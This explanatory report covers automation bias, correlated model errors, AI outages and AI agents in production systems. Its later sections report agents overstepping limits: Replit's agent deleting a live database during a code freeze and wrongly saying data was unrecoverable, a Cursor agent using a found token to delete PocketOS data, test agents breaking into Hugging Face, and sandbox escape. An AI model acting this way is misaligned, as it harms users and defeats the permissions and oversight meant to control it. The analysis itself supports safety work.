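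Explaining an AI's recommendations does not always help people catch the bad ones. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

Warnings about particular answers seem more promising. Qazi and colleagues tested them in a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 and again planted errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a score and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, though the uncertainty is wide, from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

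The traffic light was based on the average rating from three other language models. This works well if those models can detect the error. The researchers had planted the errors themselves, so there was no particular reason for other models to make the same ones. But if ChatGPT made a mistake on its own, the other models might make it too, and the light could then be green.

In another trial, specialists resisted most of the bad advice. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes pathologists who examined lung tissue with and without help from an AI model. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. In 12 of those 120, or 10 percent, a pathologist adopted the model's error and became less accurate. The pathologists therefore caught at most 90 percent of the errors, since they may also have accepted some that they would have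 made on their own.

The pathologists' AI was not a chatbot, and they could examine the tissue themselves. But people who can see the evidence don't always catch bad advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figure fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

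### Reasoning puzzles

Outside medicine, the catch rate can be much lower. Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each problem has an answer that comes to mind quickly but is wrong. For example, a notebook and a pen cost $2.20 together, and the notebook costs $2 more than the pen. Many people say the pen costs 20 cents, but it costs 10.

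Some participants could consult a chatbot as often as they liked. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), they did not know that the researchers had set it to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one.

Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports that 359 participants in an experiment followed a chatbot's correct advice 92.7 percent of the time and its wrong advice 79.8 percent of the time, a difference of only 12.9 percentage points. Across all three experiments, people accepted faulty reasoning 73.2 percent of the time and overruled it 19.7 percent of the time, according to an Ars Technica article excerpted in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*.

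Incentives and feedback raised the share of faulty AI advice that people rejected from 20 to 42 percent, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. This suggests that some participants could have found the errors but had not thought it worth the effort. Even with incentives and feedback, many people still accepted wrong answers.

Shaw told PsyPost that the puzzles were a controlled demonstration and did not fully represent how people use AI. A wrong answer to a puzzle matters little, so people may check more carefully when their own money or health is at risk. But the puzzles need only simple reasoning, and someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar tax rule is much less likely to work out the answer unaided.

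How often people catch bad advice from AI depends on whether they know the subject, whether they form an opinion before seeing the AI's answer, how convincing the wrong answer looks and what they lose by accepting it. OpenAI's faulty GPT-4o update may have made bad advice harder to catch, because people have less reason to question an answer that praises them, but nobody seems to have measured this.

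### The same wrong answer for everyone

Different advisers are likely to make different mistakes. One doctor may misremember a dose that most others remember correctly, and a pharmacist or colleague can point out the mistake. But a flaw in a widely used AI model can lead it to recommend the same wrong dose to many people in the same week, and a colleague who checks with the same chatbot may then confirm the mistake.

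If a faulty update had given one wrong answer to each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in 2025, and users had caught 60 percent of the errors, 200 million people would have acted on one. Users would have had to catch 98.3 percent to bring that down to 8.5 million, the number of Windows machines that crashed, and no catch rate in these experiments comes near that. A very widely used system can therefore mislead many people even when users catch most of its errors, though most of those misled may come to little harm.

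Checking an AI's advice with a different company's model is less useful if the two models tend to make the same mistakes. If each model gets 10 percent of questions wrong, both will be wrong on only 1 percent when their errors are independent, but on 10 percent when they always fail on the same questions. If they also give the same wrong answer, a user who compares them will take their agreement as confirmation.

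In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how similar models' mistakes are. They took answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards and counted how often, of the questions both models in a pair got wrong, the two had chosen the same wrong answer.

On Stanford University's Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs of models agreed on average 60 percent of the time when both were wrong. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices would have agreed a third of the time. On a leaderboard run by the AI company Hugging Face, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figure was 42 percent, against 12.7 percent for random choices. (Most of those questions had ten options.)

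Other things being equal, two models from the same company agreed more often than two from different companies, but only by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. More accurate models also tended to make more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Users who pick the two best models for a second opinion may therefore be choosing a pair whose errors overlap.

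These figures show how often both models agree when they are wrong, not how often both are wrong. Some of the agreement may come from the questions, since a tempting wrong option can attract many models, just as it can attract many people. If the answer key is wrong, two good models may both choose the right answer and be counted as sharing an error.

Kim and colleagues also simulated how shared errors might affect job applicants. They had 20 models rate 60 real CVs against job descriptions, and assumed that each employer would interview the top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen model, about 20 percent of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had chosen applicants independently at random, only about 0.3 percent would have got none. Some of the excluded applicants were presumably unsuitable, so errors don't explain the whole difference.

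Copies of one model provide even less variety. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of the same model traded on the answers to 50 questions in a simulated market. Together they were right 67.6 percent of the time, no better than a single copy's 70.2 percent.

The researchers measured how strongly the errors of two copies were related on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they always fail together. The average was about 0.68. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent forecasters:

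effective number = copies ÷ (1 + (copies − 1) × correlation)

Asking the same model ten times provides only about 1.4 times as much independent evidence as asking it once (10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.68)).

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, three models from different companies, on 568 forecasting questions. These correlations are weaker evidence of shared misconceptions than they seem. Each error is the difference between a forecast and what happened, so a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. Two forecasters who gave every event a 50 percent chance would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular misconception.

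The Helm and Hugging Face results are better evidence that models share mistakes, because they compare specific wrong answers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes from such findings that anyone combining models should test how they fail together instead of counting suppliers. The same test would be useful for a traffic light like the one in Qazi's second trial.

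### When ChatGPT was unavailable

An AI model can fail by giving bad advice or by not answering at all. What happens when it stops answering is some evidence of how much people depend on it. Most of the early studies use data from 2023, when fewer people used these tools and the models were much weaker, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, compared share trading during ChatGPT outages with trading at other times. Lee, in *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, reports that volume on the New York Stock Exchange was about 6 percent below average during eight major outages between February and August 2023. The drop was larger for companies with fresh news, which fits the idea that investors used ChatGPT to read announcements quickly. Xiaoxue He (2026), in *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, found a similar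 effect among small private investors, who made 6.3 percent fewer trades during outages.

Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT, which began at the start of April 2023, gave researchers another natural experiment. The first version of *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) used data on more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It reported that the output of Italian programmers, measured in software releases, fell by about 50 percent for two working days. On a typical day, only about 2.4 percent of the programmers in that part of the study released anything.

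The large fall in output disappeared in a later version of the study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covered more than 36,000 users. Kreitmeir and Raschky found no overall drop among experienced programmers during the ChatGPT ban, only a small one on routine tasks such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers were about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two working days of the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners had been losing time on ChatGPT's faulty answers. Because the ban did not cover every AI tool and programmers could get around it, the study is better evidence about losing ChatGPT than about losing AI altogether.

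Financial analysts seem to have been more affected. In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues found that analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts during the ban than foreign analysts covering the same companies.

### Outages in 2025 and 2026

Programmers now use AI far more, and newer data show a larger effect on some of their work. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled 5,868 failures of AI and related services from 2025 and 2026 and compared them with activity on Ethereum, a public blockchain that records when people release new automated trading programs and when those programs trade.

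On the day of an eight-hour outage at OpenAI or Anthropic, the number of operators releasing new trading programs fell to 67 percent of its usual level, and two days later it was at 66 percent. Three days after the outage it seemed to rise above normal, perhaps because programmers were finishing delayed work, though the rise could be chance. Over the four days, the total was about 15 percent below normal.

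The programs already in use mostly kept trading. During outages, trades that exploit price differences between exchanges ran at 99 percent of their usual rate. Wu found far fewer liquidations (forced sales of borrowers' collateral), but these depend on sudden price changes, and their timing did not clearly match the outages. He does not explain this result. The blockchain also does not show who uses AI, so the link between outages and missing releases is indirect.

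Losing one model matters much less when a good substitute is available. A US export control directive cut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for 19 days from 12 June 2026. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 and compared them with 8,908 who had stayed on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Most of the Fable users switched to Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 points lower on a standard coding test.

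Hua found that the programmers opened 4.8 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) a day before Fable's release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 after access returned. Projects accepted a slightly larger share within a week when Fable was available, but the difference of 1.4 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

Fable had been out for only three days before the suspension, so people had little time to start depending on it. The acceptance rate is also a weak measure of quality here. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, programmers accepted 95 percent of the changes themselves, and more than 90 percent of changes went through even with older models.

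### A fall in output and a full stop

A computer that crashed on 19 July 2024 produced nothing until somebody repaired it. Share trading, however, fell by only 6 percent. Releases of new trading programs fell by a third, but most still went ahead on schedule, and some of the missing ones were probably only late.

An average can hide more serious disruption to some people. Trading could fall by 6 percent because everyone traded slightly less or because a few investors stopped completely, and the studies cannot distinguish the two because they measure whole markets. But the people affected still had working computers and could read the company announcements themselves or try another chatbot.

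Some workers keep what they learn from AI. Wu cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) in which customer-support staff who had used an AI assistant for several months still worked faster when it was unavailable. Beginners who have never done the work without AI may cope less well, and may also be less able to notice when the AI is wrong.

Everyone notices when a chatbot does not answer, so an outage is easier to catch than bad advice. Cheng, the share-trading study's first author, told Lee that there was little reason to fear that the failure of one AI tool would shut down the market, because large institutions also use its competitors. He was more worried about most investors following the same AI tool, which could push a whole market in the wrong direction if its information were false. Competing chatbots can replace one that is unavailable, but they protect less well against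 false information because they may make the same mistake.

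## AI systems that act without waiting for a person

An investor who reads false information in a chatbot's answer still has to place the trade, but other AI systems block programs, turn away website visitors or change live databases without anyone approving each action. Falcon itself contains this kind of AI.

### Machine learning inside Falcon

Falcon's sensor includes machine-learning models, which use patterns in past data to estimate whether a file or a program's behaviour is malicious. CrowdStrike improves them using data from customers' sensors and its own analysts' findings. If a customer has turned on blocking, the sensor can act on a model's output before anyone sees it. A person would often respond too late, because a malicious program may do its damage in seconds. The models are much simpler than AI agents, because their output triggers a fixed response, such as stopping a program,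 and they do not plan what to do next.

The faulty content was separate from these models, but both are parts of one product. CrowdStrike builds the models into the sensor, along with the template type that had the missing input. The sensor's detection engine combines these built-in parts with the rules in content updates.

A faulty detection model would probably cause a different kind of problem, closer to McAfee's in 2010. Such a model normally classifies identical files the same way, so if it misclassified a file that Windows needs as malware, every machine with that version of the model might block the file. If the file belonged to a rare accounting program instead, a few companies would lose that program.

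The models come with new sensor versions, so customers who delay those versions would not receive a faulty model as quickly as they received channel file 291. The delay helps only if the fault appears soon after release. A model that has worked for months might still misclassify a new file that the next Windows update installs on millions of machines.

*Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) blames the outage on "a single ungoverned automated agent". (Andrew Kurtz is not George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's founder.) The paper is about the accounts and keys that give software access to other systems, and Falcon's sensor had extensive access. But the sensor was genuine, customers had installed it on purpose, and the update came from its maker, so stricter checks on the sensor's identity would not have stopped the faulty file. The sensor crashed while trying to compare two pieces of text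 and did not choose a harmful action.

### Cloudflare's bot scores

Machine learning was more closely connected with Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025. Requests to a website that uses Cloudflare pass through Cloudflare's network first. A machine-learning model there gives each request a score estimating whether it came from a person or a bot (an automated program). The website's owner can set rules that block requests based on their scores, without a person reviewing each one.

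The model bases its estimate on traits of the request, called features, which are listed in a separate file. Cloudflare rebuilds this file every five minutes and sends it to its whole network because operators of malicious bots change tactics quickly. CrowdStrike gave much the same reason for sending detection rules to all its customers at once.

The fault began with a change to database permissions at 11:05 UTC. To build the feature file, a program queried the database for the columns of a table without specifying which part of the database to search. Before the change, the program had access to only one set of columns. Afterward, it also had access to the underlying tables where the data was stored, so the query returned duplicates.

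Cloudflare's software normally used about 60 features and had reserved memory for 200. Cloudflare writes that the change more than doubled the number of rows, but the number of features must have more than tripled to exceed that limit. The newer version of the traffic-handling software then crashed instead of continuing to use the previous file.

The software crashed while loading the list of features, not because the model made a bad prediction. An oversized settings file for some other component could have caused the same failure. Still, the model is the reason the file had to change every few minutes and so much traffic depended on it.

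Some customers were still on an older version of the software that kept running but gave every request a score of zero. If those customers had rules to block bots, the rules would also have blocked many human visitors, because they acted automatically on meaningless scores. Customers whose rules did not use the scores noticed no difference, although they were on the same network and received the same faulty file.

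### Two data files compared

| | CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Cloudflare, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | A rule needed 21 inputs and the sensor supplied 20 | A file held more than 200 features and the software allowed 200 |
| Delivery | One update to all customers | A new file to the whole network every five minutes |
| Failure | Windows halted | Websites returned error pages or blocked visitors |
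| Time until withdrawal or main fix | 78 minutes | About 3 hours |
| Recovery | Days, with many repairs by hand | Mostly complete at the main fix, fully complete 2.6 hours later |

Cloudflare took more than twice as long to stop its fault as CrowdStrike did, but recovered far more quickly because its engineers ran the affected servers themselves and could still reach them. They put an older, working file into the distribution queue and restarted the traffic software, without anyone having to visit the websites' owners.

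The delay came mostly from diagnosis. An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after customers' visitors first saw errors. But Cloudflare was rolling out the database permission change gradually, and only the updated parts produced a bad file. Every five minutes the network might receive a good file or a bad one, so it recovered and failed again. The engineers at first suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosted, went down by coincidence.

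Cloudflare rolled out the original change in stages, but the resulting file went everywhere at once. CrowdStrike had similarly staged its sensor releases but not its content updates.

ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), based on outside monitoring, supports the main points of Cloudflare's account. Errors began at about 11:30 and within minutes spread to many of the services ThousandEyes monitored. They occurred when the bot-detection feature tried to evaluate requests.

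Customers could do little because most could not sign in to Cloudflare's control panel. Its login page used Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for telling people from bots, which had also failed. Cloudflare has since promised to check the files it generates as strictly as it checks material from customers, and to add more switches for turning off a feature across its network. Such a switch could have kept most traffic moving that day, but would also have let more bots through.

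### Replit's deleted database

Falcon's models and Cloudflare's scores each feed into a narrow decision, such as whether to block something. An AI agent can choose among many actions, and some agents have permission to delete a company's data.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was building an app with an agent from Replit. He described what he wanted in ordinary language and the agent wrote the code. According to SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, after nine days of work the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

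Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing should change, and had repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. The agent was still able to make changes, and did, because the freeze existed only as text in the conversation and no separate program enforced it. The app also used one database for both experiments and live data, which Lemkin had not realised.

The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. He nearly gave up on it, but Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered it himself. SaaStr described the agent's statement as a lie. A simpler explanation is that the agent, which had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, produced a plausible answer, as language models often do when they lack the facts.

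Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. He promised a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV. Replit also began separating development databases from live ones, improved its tools for restoring data and planned a mode in which the agent could discuss changes without making them. *Development and production*, in Replit's current documentation, states that the agent's sessions connect to the development database. SaaStr welcomed the changes but noted that they still did not enforce a code freeze.

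### Nine seconds at PocketOS

A similar accident in April 2026 did more harm to the people who depended on the data. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jeremy Crane, wrote that the AI coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, took nine seconds to delete the company's live database and the backups stored with it. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported a 30-hour outage.

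PocketOS kept its database with a hosting company called Railway. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, a Railway employee, explained what happened on the company's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem when it found an access token, a kind of password for software, on the user's computer. It used the token to send Railway a command to delete the database. The token gave access to everything in the account. Railway also offered tokens with narrower access, but Abdelwahab admits that the company had not made the choice clear.

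A person who deleted the same database through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent's command took effect immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both routes, so a person has time to intervene even if an agent deletes something without waiting for approval.

Crane and Railway described the damage differently, partly because they wrote at different times. Crane reported that the backups were gone. Railway later recovered all the data and explained that the deletion had made the backups disappear from its website. Railway also keeps copies elsewhere in case of disasters such as a data centre fire.

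When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the safety rules it had broken. This list is poor evidence of why the agent acted, because a model generates such an explanation afterwards, in the same way as any other text. A token without permission to delete the database would have prevented the deletion. Better-written rules might not have, since the list suggests that the rules were already available to the agent.

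### Amazon's disputed interruption

The cause of an interruption at Amazon in December 2025 is less clear. The Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a system that customers used. According to Reuters' summary of the report, the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

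Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending on Amazon's cloud services, in one of its 39 geographic regions. Amazon said it had received no customer inquiries about the interruption, which it called brief without giving a duration.

The Financial Times also described a second interruption involving AI tools. In its statement, Amazon called the claim that the interruption affected its cloud business "entirely false". Amazon had earlier said only that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service", as quoted in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system*. Both replies can be true, but they leave open whether something happened inside the company.

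Amazon argues that a person or an ordinary program with the same permissions could have caused the December interruption. It also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that the company had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools.

Permissions made the damage possible, but they do not explain why the agent deleted anything. An engineer allowed to delete a live system may go years without doing so because they know customers are using it. Abdelwahab makes this point about Railway, where an agent may not distinguish a live database from a test copy. Judging whether AI made the accident more likely would require comparing the number of harmful actions per thousand changes by agents and by people with similar access. Amazon has not published those figures.

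Amazon treated the problem as one of permissions and required a second person to review access to live systems. Such a reviewer might also have caught a bad choice by the agent.

Careful permissions limit the damage an AI agent can do only if the agent stays within them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

### Depth without the kernel

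None of the agents that deleted databases needed kernel access. The servers could keep running while the businesses that used them had no data. How deeply an agent is integrated therefore depends mainly on what it is allowed to change and whether anyone can stop the change in time.

One such accident can involve several companies. PocketOS used one company's coding tool, another's AI model and a third's servers. Many other businesses use the same suppliers, as many used Falcon, so a change by any supplier can alter how agents behave at otherwise unrelated businesses. If a new version of a model were more likely to delete and rebuild a system than to repair it, every tool that switched to it might become riskier on the same day.

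The harm would differ from that of July 2024, though. A single test would have exposed CrowdStrike's faulty rule, but an agent's errors are much less regular. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other agencies, warns that an agent may respond differently to identical prompts. This can happen because a language model generates text partly at random, and because the earlier conversation or the state of the computer may differ.

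Suppose an agent makes a destructive mistake in one task out of 1,000. A company that tests it on 3,000 tasks has about a 5 percent chance of seeing no such mistake. If customers then give the agent a million tasks a day, it will make about 1,000 destructive mistakes daily. A staged release to 1 percent of customers would still result in about ten a day, each at a different company and resembling a local accident. Somebody would have to collect the reports and notice what they had in common.

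This irregularity also helps, because many agents are unlikely to delete their databases in the same minute. But agents also depend on ordinary software, which can fail everywhere at once. A damaged file listing the tools agents may use could stop every agent that loads it, much as the feature file stopped Cloudflare's traffic software.

### What a central rollback cannot reverse

A supplier can reverse a model update, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but if the update made agents more destructive, restoring the earlier version cannot bring back records they have deleted or recall payments they have made.

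Withdrawing channel file 291 did not repair the crashed computers, but the damage was uniform, so one set of instructions worked for nearly all of them. AI agents can damage each customer's systems in a different way. One company may have to restore a database, while another has to find 40 altered invoices among thousands of correct ones. Backups can also be out of date. If a company last backed up its database at midnight and an agent deletes it at 3 p.m., the company loses 15 hours of bookings unless it recorded them elsewhere.

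In a small case from Australia, an AI agent harmed someone who had never used it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes a news report about an agent that a user had asked to book gym classes. The agent altered the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed, and it removed another customer from a waiting list. It could not reverse the removal. The user could have rejected a bad suggestion from a chatbot, but the other customer had no say in what the agent did.

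Recovery should not depend on the agent that caused the damage. Replit's agent wrongly told Lemkin that there was nothing to restore. PocketOS got its data back because Railway had copies that the delete command did not destroy. Railway's general advice is to make destructive actions slow and recoverable ones fast.

### Limits on agents in Windows

Microsoft has begun to build limits on agents into Windows. It started with Copilot Actions, an experimental feature in which an AI system clicks, types and scrolls in a user's applications. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) records the feature's gradual release from November 2025 to Windows Insiders, who volunteer to test early versions of Windows.

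The feature is off unless the user turns it on. According to Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025), agents get their own standard account, so Windows can give them fewer rights than the person they work for. They also work in a separate desktop with a limited view of what the user is doing. Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025) adds that agents must carry a revocable digital signature from a trusted source. Revoking the signature could stop a harmful agent on many machines, but it would not undo what the agent had already done.

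In June 2026, Microsoft announced broader controls in *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026), which introduced an early preview of Execution Containers. This software lets developers define what an agent may access, and Windows enforces those limits. One option confines the code an agent generates to its own process and restricts the files it can open and the internet addresses it can contact. GitHub's Copilot command-line tool already used this option for the code it generates.

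A stronger option gives the agent a separate Windows session under its own account, away from the user's screen, clipboard and keyboard. Windows then records the agent's actions separately from the person's, which would make it easier to find the altered invoices after an accident. The initial release covered only agents that do not need to use a desktop.

A process limit of this kind could have prevented the PocketOS deletion by blocking either the agent's connection to Railway or its ability to read the file that held the access token. But a developer who wants an agent to update a service at Railway has to allow that connection. Windows can restrict which address the agent contacts, but Railway has to decide what each token permits. Such controls would have helped even less in Replit's accident, because its agent worked on Replit's own systems.

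Agents might also escape their sandboxes, the restricted environments in which they run, and Microsoft acknowledges that language models are getting better at this. It plans to offer small virtual machines, which isolate the agent at a lower level than Windows. Companies can already run agents on a separate Windows computer in Microsoft's cloud and discard that computer if something goes wrong. This protects the employee's machine, but not a payment system the agent has permission to use.

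OpenAI, Nvidia and other companies are working with Microsoft on these containers. Shared controls save each company from inventing its own, but they also add another component that many products depend on. An error in the part that enforces the rules could stop the companies' agents from working, or quietly give them access their owners had forbidden.

### Official advice for critical systems

Government agencies are more cautious about where to use agents. In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate published its guidance jointly with the American agencies CISA and the National Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that do not involve sensitive information. They also suggest considering whether a simpler solution would do, such as dropping a repetitive task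 that has little value.

That advice is well behind current practice. CISA (2026), announcing the guidance, said that organisations were increasingly putting agents into "mission-critical environments".

The agencies' main technical recommendation is least privilege, giving an agent only the access it needs for its task. In one of their examples, an organisation lets an agent install security patches and gives it broad permission to change files. Someone then asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, deleting records that investigators would need after an attack. It should never have had permission to delete them, regardless of who made the request.

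An agent told to keep a system running as much as possible might turn off security updates, because some of them require a restart. It would meet its target for a while but leave the system open to attack.

The agencies want a person to approve any action that would do serious harm or be hard to reverse. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. They should also keep a way to return to an earlier version, limit how far a failure can spread, and expand an agent's access gradually. If the agent is uncertain, it should stop and ask.

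Human approval is only as reliable as the reviewer, and people miss many of an AI's mistakes. It also reduces the speed that makes agents attractive. The agencies therefore suggest having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and adding a person when the stakes are high. Several agents can catch a mistake that only one of them makes, but they are less likely to catch one that their models share.
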